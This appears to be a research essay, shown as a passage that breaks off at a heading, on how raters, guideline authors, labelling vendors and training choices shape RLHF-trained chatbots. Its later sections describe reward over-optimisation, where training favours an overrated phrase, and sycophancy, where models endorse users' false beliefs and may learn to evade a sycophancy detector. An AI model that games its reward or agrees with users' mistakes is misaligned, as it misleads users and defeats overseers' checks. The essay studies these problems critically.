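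The researchers then used the reward models to train language models and asked the trained models which answer in each HH-RLHF pair was better. Llama 3's ranking of the principles differed from the raters' on 71.2 percent of pairs, up from 69.0 percent before this training, and Mistral's on 43.9 percent, up from 39.1 percent. Both models also moved slightly further from the raters on PKU-SafeRLHF, but all these changes are within the margin of error. The researchers conclude that RLHF may fail to pass human discretion on to a language model even if the reward model has learned it.

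However, their test may have missed the effect of training. RLHF changes the answers a model writes, but the researchers measured which of two existing answers a model picks. A model could learn to write answers that raters like without becoming a better judge of other answers. Researchers could check this by giving the trained models prompts on which the principles conflict and seeing which principle the models' own answers follow.

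### Replacing the raters or rewriting the criteria

In a hypothetical set of 100 comparisons, a company's written criteria settle 70. In each of the other 30, one answer responds to the user's question at once and the other first asks for a missing detail. The criteria conflict in these cases because they tell raters both to help right away and to avoid making assumptions about the user.

Raters in Manila pick the direct answer in 18 of these 30 comparisons. If the company hires raters in Nairobi instead, they pick it in only 9, all of which are among the 18. Replacing the raters therefore changes 9 labels out of 100. In general, the number of labels that change is the number of comparisons the criteria leave open, multiplied by the share of those on which the two groups of raters differ:

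30 × 0.30 = 9

Now suppose the company keeps the raters in Manila and rewrites the criteria. The guideline authors add a rule that the model should ask first whenever the question is about money, which settles 10 of the 30 open comparisons. The Manila raters had picked the direct answer in 6 of these, so 6 labels change. The authors also decide that a correct answer that explains its reasoning should beat a shorter correct one, which reverses 25 of the 70 settled comparisons. The new criteria change 31 labels in total.

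| Change | 70 settled comparisons | 10 open ones about money | 20 other open ones | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New raters | 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| New criteria | 25 | 6 | 0 | 31 |
| Both | 25 | 6 | 4 | 35 |

Replacing the Manila raters with the Nairobi raters changes 9 labels, and rewriting the guidelines changes 31. Making both changes affects 35 labels, not 40, because five labels on money questions change either way. The Nairobi raters would have asked first in those five cases, and the new rule produces the same labels, so the five are not due to the raters or the guidelines alone. The rewrite also reduces the raters' influence, because replacing the Manila raters after it would change only 4 labels.

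The criteria matter more in this example because I made them detailed. If the company had only told raters to pick the better answer, all 100 comparisons would be left to the raters' judgment. Two groups that still differed on 30 percent of those comparisons would disagree on 30 labels. Röttger and colleagues also found frequent disagreement among raters who had only a short definition of hate speech.

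The count is also right only if raters always follow the criteria. Suppose each group goes against them in 7 of the 70 comparisons that the criteria settle, and only 2 of those are the same for both groups. Then the groups differ on another 10 labels, and replacing the raters changes 19 labels instead of 9. Raters who ignore or misunderstand the criteria have more influence than the guideline authors meant to give them.

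Nine labels out of 100 may still have a large effect, because they all concern the same habit. The Manila raters favored direct answers by 18 to 12, the same 60 percent as in the earlier example of hedged answers, so a reward model trained on their labels would score direct answers about 0.4 points higher than asking first. The Nairobi raters favored asking first by 21 to 9, so a model trained on theirs would score direct answers about 0.85 points lower. A chatbot trained with the Manila reward model would therefore learn to answer at once, while one trained with the Nairobi model would learn to ask a question first. If the nine labels had concerned unrelated habits, users would probably not notice the difference.

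### Training on the ratings of different groups

Ali and colleagues ran a test close to the one in this example. They trained models on different groups' ratings of the same answers, all to prompts about gender.

Some groups judged the answers differently. Men had 18 percent lower odds than women of rating an answer as more toxic. Conservatives had 27 percent higher odds than liberals of rating an answer as more emotionally aware, meaning that it recognized and considered the user's feelings. Black participants had 44 percent higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness. Living in Germany or the United States made no detectable difference to ratings of any of the five qualities.

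People within the same group often disagreed about toxicity, with chance-corrected agreement between 0.33 and 0.44 in each group. Training on women's ratings instead of men's therefore replaces one very mixed set of opinions with another. Groups chosen because their views differed sharply from each other's would presumably have produced larger differences.

The researchers fine-tuned seven open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers from 0 to 1. Besides changing the raters, they varied three choices that a developer makes: whether to record ratings on a five-point scale or as yes-or-no answers, whether to keep every rating of an answer or reduce them to one by different rules, and whether to train with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) or Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO has the model write several answers to a prompt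 and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

The table gives the difference in average score between the two models in each comparison. I worked out the figures for the developer's choices by subtracting the published effects.

| Comparison | Toxicity | Emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Women's or men's ratings | 0.035 | None detected |
| Liberals' or conservatives' ratings | None detected | 0.049 |
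| White or Black participants' ratings | None detected | 0.046 |
| Five-point or yes-or-no scale | 0.044 | Not tested |
| Every rating or the majority vote | 0.084 | Not tested |
| Every rating or only unanimous ones | 0.203 | Not tested |
| DPO or GRPO | 0.139 | 0.055 |

The raters affected only the quality the models were trained on. A model trained on women's toxicity ratings was no more or less emotionally aware than one trained on men's. For toxicity, the developer's choices mattered more than the raters' gender, although the choice of scale mattered only slightly more. For emotional awareness, the training method mattered about as much as whether the raters were liberal or conservative. The experiment therefore doesn't show that technical choices always outweigh the choice of raters.

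The amount of data can explain only part of the majority vote's weaker result. Averaging also leaves one rating per answer, but it reduced toxicity by 0.229 compared with the untrained version of the model, while the majority vote reduced it by 0.158. Keeping every rating reduced it by 0.242, only a little more than averaging. Keeping only unanimous ratings reduced it by 0.039, but this discarded most of the data because participants disagreed about roughly 85 percent of the answers.

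Raters still use discretion when a majority vote settles their disagreements. If two raters find an answer insulting and one finds it funny, the vote discards the third rater's judgment. By choosing majority voting, the company has decided that this judgment should not count, even though no one at the company has looked at the answer.

GPT-4o-mini scored the answers, so its standards also affected the results. White and liberal participants were less likely to call an answer emotionally aware, and models trained on their ratings scored higher on emotional awareness. Stricter raters may teach a model more about the difference between good and bad answers, or GPT-4o-mini's standards for emotional awareness may be closer to those of White and liberal participants. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85 percent of the time. That makes the scores more credible, but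 it doesn't show whether Black or conservative participants would have agreed with them.

### Experts who fill the same gap differently

A company might hope to reduce discretion by hiring experts, who share training and professional guidelines. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers to invented messages about mental health. The answers came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model had written each answer. They used a detailed rubric to score each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and the severity of potential harm. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings.

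The psychiatrists still agreed poorly. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or error. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors and was 0.269 overall. Researchers usually consider values below 0.40 poor.

Averaging several raters gives a more stable score. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has this reliability:

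reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For three psychiatrists and r = 0.269, the formula gives 0.525, which is fair. By the same formula, it would take nine psychiatrists to reach 0.75, the usual threshold for excellent, and 32 for the factor with the lowest agreement.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more raters would solve the problem, because the average may represent a standard that no psychiatrist holds. Raters agreed least on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers," which covers how clear an answer is about the limits of a chatbot. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. These included 163 of the 170 answers that Rater A gave a 4, and averaging those two scores gives a 3, which neither rater chose.

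Interviews with the raters showed why their scores differed. Rater C gave a high score only if an answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. The rubric and the calibration session allowed both interpretations, and each psychiatrist applied a personal rule.

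The researchers see this as a conflict over values that better measurement can't resolve. That may be true of the psychiatrists' views, but a guideline author could end the disagreement in the ratings with one sentence, such as "An answer that doesn't say it comes from an AI can't score above 2." Rater A would probably apply the rule, even while thinking it too strict. The ratings would then agree much more and would reflect the guideline author's view, or Rater C's if the author had asked Rater C for advice. Low agreement among experts can therefore mean that they disagree deeply, that the criteria are incomplete, or both.

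The psychiatrists disagreed most about some of the most dangerous situations. On average, ratings of answers that might encourage suicidal thoughts differed from the three raters' mean by 0.60 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.46 for answers that might punish behavior related to attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The gap is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The interviews suggest that the raters disagreed because they had different priorities. Rater A looked first for anything that could hurt the user, while Rater B worried that a safe but cold answer would make someone close the chat and never reach out again. Both concerns are serious when a user mentions suicide, and a rubric that scores safety and empathy separately doesn't set a priority between them.

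The researchers didn't train a model on these ratings, and the same psychiatrists might agree more on preference labels than they did here. A lenient psychiatrist may give two answers a 4 and a 5, while a strict one gives them a 2 and a 3. The intraclass correlation counts that as disagreement, even though both would pick the same answer. But comparisons wouldn't help much with boundaries, because Rater C gave nearly every answer the same score. Rater C would usually have to choose between answers that seemed equally bad, and would need a reason other than boundaries to pick one.

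## What the labeling vendor decides

If a different psychiatrist had replaced Rater C, the scores for boundaries would probably have been very different. In a commercial project, a labeling vendor usually picks the raters, explains the developer's criteria to them, checks their work, drops some and decides what to pay the rest.

A developer that already uses several vendors could test their influence by sending two of them the same criteria and the same comparisons. If one vendor's raters keep favoring shorter answers, that vendor has added a standard of its own, perhaps without meaning to. If a vendor's raters choose what the guideline authors would have chosen, the vendor is enforcing the developer's standard. If the two sets of labels differ in no particular direction, at least one vendor has added noise, meaning errors that follow no standard. The public evidence comes from fieldwork,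 leaked documents, interviews and one survey, so it shows more about what vendors do than about how much their choices change a model.

### Whom the vendor recruits

The way a labeling vendor advertises affects who applies. *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (Bansal, 2025), a Guardian article, describes how a recruiter messaged Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer in Texas, on LinkedIn in spring 2024 about a vaguely titled writing job. She became one of thousands of people rating Google's AI products through GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi. People who answer a message about a writing job probably care about prose, and they may mark down a clumsy but correct answer more than a nurse would.

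Mercor, which recruits people to train AI models, looks for specialists. Its chief executive told CBS News, in *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, that it hires everyone from chess champions to wine hobbyists. Mercor says its AI training jobs pay $105 an hour on average, with generalists getting $50 and psychiatry experts up to $350. Anyone can test a chess champion's advice by playing the move, but there is no similar test for which wine goes with dinner. If the developer gives little guidance on wine, the chatbot's recommendations will depend partly on whether Mercor chooses sommeliers or keen amateurs to train it.

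Other vendors pay far less. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15 of them between April and July 2025. The median wage was $15 an hour. About a third reported a disability, and some said they needed work they could do from home. The union, part of the Communications Workers of America, campaigns for better conditions in these jobs. Respondents came from social media and worker networks, which may have attracted the most dissatisfied workers, so the percentages are better evidence that a problem exists than of how common it is.

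A vendor's choice of raters adds a standard mainly where the criteria leave room for judgment, as the short definitions did in the experiment by Ali and colleagues. Raters' credentials may make no difference to the labels. A worker with a PhD told the union that the vendor had wanted experts in particular areas of biology, but that people without advanced degrees now did the same tasks. A developer can keep some control over this choice by testing candidates itself, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

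Raters may not know whose standard they should apply. According to CBS News, job postings usually don't name the developer, and workers must sign nondisclosure agreements. A rater who doesn't know which company the work is for can't consult its published policy and has to rely on what the vendor passes on.

### How the criteria reach the raters

The most detailed study of this step is about image labeling. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) did several weeks of fieldwork at a firm in Buenos Aires with about 200 workers and one in Sofia with about 60 freelancers. They also interviewed managers at other labeling firms and staff at a company that uses labeled images.

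In one Sofia project, a client sent a short email asking for faces in photographs to be labeled by two sexes, several age bands and seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. The workers saw no difficulty in applying these categories. When a researcher asked how anyone could tell that a person was over 65, the project manager zoomed in on the skin around the eyes and said that everything was clear. He also thought the "woman" category started at 15, although the email said 16.

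The workers received the client's categories unchanged, and nobody at the firm added an eighth ethnicity or asked why there were seven. The wrong age adds only a little noise, but the wrinkles could matter more. If the manager taught the other workers to judge age by wrinkles, the firm would have added its own rule, and workers would tend to mislabel the ages of people who had spent their lives outdoors.

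In another project, workers marked damage on photographs of cars. The firm's founder explained the client's instructions in English, and the project manager translated them into Arabic for workers who knew little English. Workers at home sent him questions, and he called them into the office when their labels looked inconsistent. His reading of the instructions could easily become the whole team's. But the firm treated the client as the final authority. The founder said that if workers were unsure about the faces, the firm would ask the client and usually do what it said.

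The Buenos Aires firm once had to invent the labeling categories itself. A company that was trying out several labeling firms asked it to count and classify vehicles in video from a gas station. The workers settled on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks. They worried about whether an ambulance needed its own category. The firm's quality analyst said they were trying to guess what the client would value most.

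This complicates the test with two vendors. Another firm might have put SUVs with cars, so the labels depend on the vendor. But the vendor's staff were trying to match the client's standard before the client had stated one, and would have changed the categories if the client had asked. When asked, people at both firms and the managers at other firms defined quality in roughly the same way, as doing what the client expects.

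Miceli and colleagues conclude that earlier research put too much weight on individual workers' biases and too little on the people above them. Their evidence supports this for images, where the client usually supplies a list of labels. It is weaker for chatbots, because a client can't list every way an answer may be condescending. Both firms also hired mainly poor people or refugees, who may have been reluctant to argue with whoever was paying.

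Chatbot raters describe a messier process. A fact checker in Florida told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that instructions often seemed thrown together and went through three or four revisions in a row, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75 percent of unusable work. A GlobalLogic worker described having to reach 97 percent accuracy using documents that didn't cover many of the answers that came up. If those answers called for judgments of quality, raters could reach 97 percent only by learning what the checker wanted, since OpenAI's own researchers agreed with one another about summaries far less often than that.

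### Project Lily

OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and judge the replies, according to *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published on September 14 by the technology news site 404 Media. Cox saw leaked internal documents and real prompts, and spoke to an unnamed person who worked with the prompts.

The contractors are called prompt reviewers. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, which summarizes Cox's article, a reviewer reads an excerpt from a conversation and a summary of the user's past interactions with ChatGPT. The reviewer writes down what the user was trying to accomplish, then critiques several versions of the reply and rates each from 1 to 7. The firm Crossing Hurdles recruited some of the reviewers, and Mercor handled their pay, which one contractor put at more than $50 an hour.

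According to the documents, reviewers should steer ChatGPT toward less flattery, fewer emojis and a more professional tone without "AI-speak." They should also steer it away from posing as a person. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports that ChatGPT may tell a user "I found some information," but may not begin a sentence with "as a chef, I like to" or claim to know what an experience is like. Reviewers don't check facts beyond flagging obvious mistakes, so other people or tests presumably cover accuracy.

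OpenAI had a strong reason to choose these targets, because several lawsuits allege that an earlier model, GPT-4o, was so sycophantic that it contributed to users' suicides. The targets appear to be OpenAI's, and the published accounts contain no sign that Mercor or Crossing Hurdles wrote any of them. On this evidence, the vendors supplied and paid the reviewers, and a reviewer who marks down a response for using an emoji is applying OpenAI's standard.

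Reviewers still have to decide how much "AI-speak" is too much. They also have to infer what the user wanted, as InstructGPT's raters did, though they can use the conversation and the user's history. As with strict and lenient psychiatrists, recruiting stricter reviewers would matter little if OpenAI only compares one reviewer's scores for versions of the same reply. It would matter more if OpenAI averages scores across reviewers and some replies happen to be scored by stricter ones.

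One anonymous contractor said that the work was "very rote" and that the guidelines kept changing and sometimes contradicted one another. This is one person's account, but it resembles what the Florida fact checker told the union about a different job. Suppose the guidelines count "Great question!" as flattery in March and as ordinary politeness in May. A reviewer who follows them faithfully rates the same reply 3 in March and 5 in May. Anyone who later looked only at the ratings would think the reviewer was inconsistent, when in fact the guidelines had changed. A developer would need to store the guideline version with each rating to tell the difference. It is unclear whether OpenAI or a firm relaying its wishes changed the contractor's guidelines.

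OpenAI's published replies discuss privacy but do not address the guidelines. The company told Cox that it filters out names, addresses and similar details before reviewers see a conversation, and acknowledged that the filter can miss some personal information. When Cox asked whether OpenAI had ever explicitly told users that contractors might read their prompts, the company did not answer directly. After publication, it pointed him to a page stating that people may review content to improve the models. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review, which it said applies to users who have opted in.

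### Audits and dismissals

In 2020, OpenAI's researchers could discuss a disagreement with a rater by video call. That isn't practical on projects with more than 10,000 contractors, a size mentioned in an internal document that Cox (2026) obtained for *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Some contractors on OpenAI's projects therefore review the work of others.

Vendors often audit raters with gold labels, which are answers that the developer or vendor has fixed in advance. The audit enforces the guideline authors' standard if they fixed the answers, but if the vendor did, raters keep their jobs by matching the vendor's reading of the criteria. Most of Scale AI's raters did so in 2019, when they were tested against the answers of a few trusted colleagues. A Telus worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company scored raters every week on quality-control tasks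 but didn't train them for the more complicated ones.

Raters also have trouble learning what earns a good audit result. In the union's survey, 50 percent found the metrics for staying in good standing somewhat unclear, 36 percent very unclear and 14 percent completely clear. Nearly a third had been suspended. Someone who had worked for Outlier, a rating platform, said that a reviewer without business expertise had marked down their answer on a business topic. The worker also said that managers often avoided the work of a proper appeal by telling people to do more tasks and raise their average.

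Dismissing raters who disagree with reviewers moves the remaining labels toward the reviewers' views, as happened at OpenAI in 2020. Random dismissals don't have this effect. One worker with a PhD described the layoffs as random and unrelated to performance. If so, the vendor lost some experienced raters, but the layoffs didn't favor any particular standard.

### Raters who use AI or choose badly on purpose

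Cox's second article drew on internal documents and three contractors on OpenAI projects, all anonymous because they weren't allowed to speak to the press. Two of them worked for Mercor. All three said reviewers must not use AI in their work, and two said people had lost their jobs for doing so. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

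One of the documents tells reviewers how to catch AI use by contractors. It bars them from using AI detectors, which it describes as unreliable, and AI tools, including Grammarly and machine translation. They should judge the overall pattern and not tell the contractor what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide. Signs include repetitive wording, many em dashes and work finished very quickly. One contractor said that people often post examples in a Slack channel to ask whether they are AI, and that the answer is usually yes. The account does not show whether anyone confirmed those verdicts. Some people naturally write that way or work fast, and if reviewers remove them too, the audit selects raters partly by prose style. That standard would be the reviewers' own, even though the ban on AI use may come from OpenAI.

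Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes people when it confirms a case. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports that OpenAI gave no detailed public reply.

A contractor who asks a chatbot which answer is better submits the chatbot's preference as a human one, and the chatbot may come from a competitor. A developer that openly uses an AI judge knows which model is judging and can check its work. It is unclear how many of the dismissed contractors let AI choose for them and how many used it only to write up their own choices, in which case the ratings would still be theirs.

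A fourth anonymous contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, said they sometimes picked an answer at random or deliberately chose the worst one. They doubted this made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too.

A calculation suggests that the doubt is reasonable. Return to the earlier example in which raters prefer hedged answers in 60 percent of pairs that are otherwise alike. Suppose that a share s of the labels now comes from people who don't judge the answers honestly, and that they pick the hedged answer with frequency q. The hedged answer then wins this often:

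observed share = (1 − s) × 0.60 + s × q

The table shows the resulting gap in the reward model's scores for s = 0.10. All the figures are invented because no one has published the real share of such labels.

| Where 10% of the labels come from | q | Hedged answer wins | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest raters, like the rest | 0.60 | 60% | 0.41 |
| Raters choosing at random | 0.50 | 59% | 0.36 |
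| Raters choosing the answer they think worse | 0.40 | 58% | 0.32 |
| Raters copying a chatbot that favors hedging | 0.90 | 63% | 0.53 |

Random choices shrink the gap slightly, and deliberately bad choices shrink it about twice as much. Both weaken the influence of the raters and the guideline authors, so the model keeps more of what it had learned before, but neither adds a new preference. In this example, saboteurs would have to supply more than half of the labels to make the model prefer direct answers. They could do more damage on a rare topic where one of them is the only rater.

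The copied labels strengthen the habit, even though the contractors who submitted them never compared the answers. Contractors who all consult similar chatbots will also agree with one another, so a vendor that measures quality by agreement could mistake them for its best raters.

### Pay and time limits

In the union's survey, 69 percent of raters had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A Telus worker described having five minutes to check a video that might run for three hours, and losing pay for any time beyond the five minutes. A former Outlier worker said raters had five minutes to read, grade and comment on essay-length answers.

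These complaints come from a union's report, but others have found the same thing. In 2023, Bloomberg saw documents that gave Google's contract raters complicated instructions and as little as three minutes to audit an answer, as quoted in OSNews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked*. Ten of the Google raters the Guardian interviewed in 2025 also described increasingly tight deadlines, according to Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*.

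Hurried work probably adds some noise, but people in a hurry also tend to take the same shortcuts, and a shared shortcut works like a standard. This may have happened with the raters in 2019 who seemed to look mainly for copying.

Suppose a rater has five minutes to compare two answers that each make ten factual claims, and checking a claim takes 30 seconds. The rater can check only ten of the twenty claims. A rater who starts at the top and checks the first five in each answer will miss an error in the ninth claim, and will prefer that answer to one with an error in its second claim. Over thousands of comparisons, the reward model would learn to penalize early mistakes far more than late ones. No one at the developer or the vendor would have wanted that, and raters would still have written instructions to value accuracy throughout.

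Raters who skip tasks that take too long can also change which comparisons get labels. More than 60 percent of survey respondents said they skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because the time was too short. Long and technical answers would then go mostly to raters willing to work fast or unpaid. A developer could check for both effects by giving the same comparisons to two groups of raters from one vendor, with a five-minute limit for one group and no limit for the other.

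It isn't always clear whether the vendor or the developer decides how fast raters must work. One worker on Google projects recalled the man in charge of rating warning raters that they would lose their jobs if they didn't speed up, because the firm hadn't yet won the project. A vendor that promises fast work to win a contract is in effect deciding how carefully raters will read. If the developer demanded that speed, the hurried labels reflect the developer's priorities, though not the ones in its written criteria.

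Google disputes that its raters shape its models in this way. One GlobalLogic rater told the Guardian that she had to work faster on material about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, and that she imagined someone newly diagnosed searching for what she was editing. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* quotes Google's reply that quality raters' feedback helps it measure how well its systems work but does "not directly impact our algorithms or models." If so, a rushed judgment about chemotherapy affects the model only when Google's staff look at the scores and decide to change something.

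## What training and release decisions add

After collecting raters' labels, the developer trains a reward model on them, uses its scores to train a language model, and picks a version to release. Each step can add behavior that no rater or guideline author wanted, so the finished model can differ from everyone's standards, including the developer's own.

### Where reward models depart from their labels

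A reward model scores answers that nobody has judged, so it extends whatever pattern it found in the labels. It doesn't even reproduce all the labels it learned from. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a small open reward model that the OpenAssistant project had trained partly on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. In 26 percent of the dataset's 160,800 pairs, the model scored the rater's rejected answer higher. An earlier version, trained only on other data, did so in 43 percent. Training on HH-RLHF resolved disagreements with the raters in about a quarter of all pairs, but created new ones in 8 percent.

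Disagreement among raters could explain some of these mismatches. If a share a of raters would pick the more popular answer in a pair, two raters pick the same answer this often:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

InstructGPT's raters agreed on about 73 percent of comparisons. If raters split in the same proportion on every pair, about 84 percent of them prefer the more popular answer, so a reward model that always favored that answer would still miss 16 percent of individual labels. If Anthropic's raters agreed about as often, rater disagreement could account for more than half of the 26 percent of labels its reward model missed, and the reward model could be closer to the typical rater than the individual labels are.

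Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo judge which answer in each pair was more helpful or harmless. It found no difference in 73 percent of pairs. Where it found one, it agreed with the rater in 86 percent of the pairs where both versions of the reward model had also agreed with the rater, but in only 34 percent of those where neither had. So in many disputed pairs, the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo, which were trained separately, both disagreed with the rater. The researchers attribute part of this to ambiguous pairs and suspect that the models share an idea of helpfulness and harmlessness, perhaps from similar training text. If so, an idea that neither Anthropic nor its raters wrote down prevailed over some raters' choices. But some of those raters may have clicked the wrong answer. GPT-4 Turbo's judgments can't distinguish between these explanations, but having a few new raters judge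 the same pairs could.

When another language model rewrote about 1 percent of the pairs, the reward model's agreement with the raters fell from 74 to 71 percent, even though the answers were still as helpful and harmless as before, according to GPT-4 Turbo. Changes in how positive an answer sounded predicted some of the new disagreements.

The developer's data and training staff are best placed to prevent such errors. They can send disputed pairs to more raters, drop pairs that nobody can tell apart, and read the cases where the reward model contradicts a label. The guideline authors can help only if someone shows them those cases. Larger reward models may make fewer errors than this one, which had only 435 million parameters, but they won't resolve pairs on which the raters disagree.

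### What the pretrained model brings

Developers usually make a reward model by taking an existing language model and training it to produce scores instead of text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested how much of the starting model's values remain after this training. In earlier work, Christian and colleagues compared two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference labels. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the model built on Google's Gemma scored forms of "Love" highest, and the model built on Meta's Llama scored forms of "Freedom" highest.

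The 2026 experiments extended this to ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing ever. The researchers used the models to score every word in two lists from psychology, one about achieving individual goals and one about relationships. Llama-based models ranked words such as "success" and "capability" higher than Gemma-based models did on the positive questions, while Gemma-based models ranked words such as "friends" higher. The pattern reversed on the questions about the worst thing ever.

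These ten models differed in more than their starting point, so the researchers then trained their own from small versions of Llama and Gemma. They kept the labels and every training setting the same to isolate the effect of the starting model. The gap between the two narrowed early in training, but with about 77,000 preference labels it then stopped narrowing. It took roughly 100,000 labels from another collection to bring the two close together. A reward model built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both after 100,000 labels. Another team's models kept a large gap after more than 630,000, although that team's method deliberately preserves part of the starting model.

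The starting models had already had some feedback training, so the difference might have come from Google's and Meta's raters instead of the pretraining text. The researchers found the same split in the purely pretrained versions, which makes that unlikely. A more serious limit is that the test uses one-word answers to big questions. A preference for "Freedom" over "Love" may have no visible effect on advice about a broken dishwasher but could have a large effect on advice about leaving a spouse. The researchers did not train any chatbots on these scores to test this.

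Raters can't prevent a starting model's leanings from carrying over, because they label answers without knowing which model will learn from the labels. Guideline authors could write a rule against a particular leaning, but only after noticing it. The developer chooses the starting model, usually for its performance and cost.

### How training magnifies a small preference

The pretrained model also affects the result directly, because training adjusts the language model's existing habits. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze an ideal version of RLHF in which training finds the best possible balance between high scores and staying close to the starting model. The probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x is then:

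new probability = old probability × e^(β × r(x, y)) / Z

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The developer sets β, the optimization strength. A higher β pushes the model harder toward high scores and lets it move further from the starting model.

In the earlier example, raters preferred hedged answers in 60 percent of pairs, and the reward model scored those answers about 0.4 points higher. Under the formula, each one-unit increase in β multiplies the odds of a hedged answer by 1.5. The table shows how often the trained model would hedge.

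| Hedged answers before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 46% | 86% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |

When β is 1 and the starting model is equally likely to hedge or answer directly, the trained model hedges exactly as often as raters preferred hedging. When β is 10, it hedges almost every time, though four raters in ten would have picked the direct answer. The rows differ only in the starting model, so two developers with the same labels and β could release one chatbot that almost always hedges and another that hedges about a third of the time.

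Training can also favor answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly, a problem researchers call over-optimization. Suppose a question contains a false claim, and the model at first agrees with it half the time. Answers that correct the claim score 1. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers score 0, but one in ten uses a phrase that the reward model overrates, and scores 3. Agreeing answers average only 0.3, so the reward model seems to favor correction. When β, which sets how strongly training favors high scores, is 0.5, training lowers the share of agreeing answers to 45 percent, but raising β to 2 increases the share to 85 percent, and nearly all of those answers contain the overrated phrase.

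Shapira and colleagues show that such reversals are possible in their framework. They can happen even if no rater likes the phrase, because the reward model may have been trained on very few labels for answers like these and scored them wrongly. A developer who tested only a lightly trained version would conclude that training had reduced the problem. The training staff therefore need to repeat their tests as they raise β, which only they can lower.

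### Whether raters taught models to agree

Sycophancy is a model's habit of agreeing with users when it should correct them. It often grows during feedback training, and a common explanation is that raters like answers that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) supports this explanation with an analysis of the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The researchers recorded 23 features of each pair of answers and checked which predicted the rater's choice. Other things being equal, matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. But the reward model they studied also favored truthful answers.

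*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong. It uses a language model to grade how strongly answers agreed with users in three datasets: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a website vote on two models' answers; and Community Alignment, where people in five countries choose among four answers. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more strongly than the alternative.

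| Dataset | More strongly | Equally | Less strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

In HH-RLHF, raters preferred agreement by 14.5 percentage points when users made correct factual claims, but by only 3.4 points when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships. For those invalid claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favored agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favored disagreement. A visitor voting on answers to a personal question may well want support. The developer's choice of whom to ask, and about what, seems to matter as much as any general human liking for flattery.

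The HH-RLHF figures suggest that a model could become sycophantic even if its raters aren't. If raters mostly reward agreement with users who are right, a reward model may learn to reward agreement even with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it. If this happens, the trained model could tell someone that a bad plan is good even though every label was defensible.

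Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favor answers that endorse a user's mistake. They took factual questions to which the user had added a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure," and had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one that scored highest. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward model had favored endorsement, and less sycophantic on the others.

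This is good evidence that a reward model's leanings predict what optimization will do, but weaker evidence about raters. The paper traces the leaning to raters' biases by assuming that the reward model learns their preferences perfectly, but the public reward models in the experiment surely did not. Some of their leaning may have come from the pretrained model or from labels about other subjects. Researchers would need to replace the labels and train again to find out.

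The researchers also propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that keeps the model from becoming more sycophantic than it was before this training. That makes the starting model's rate of agreement the standard, although nobody chose that rate. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model could learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

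### Traits that no guideline asked for

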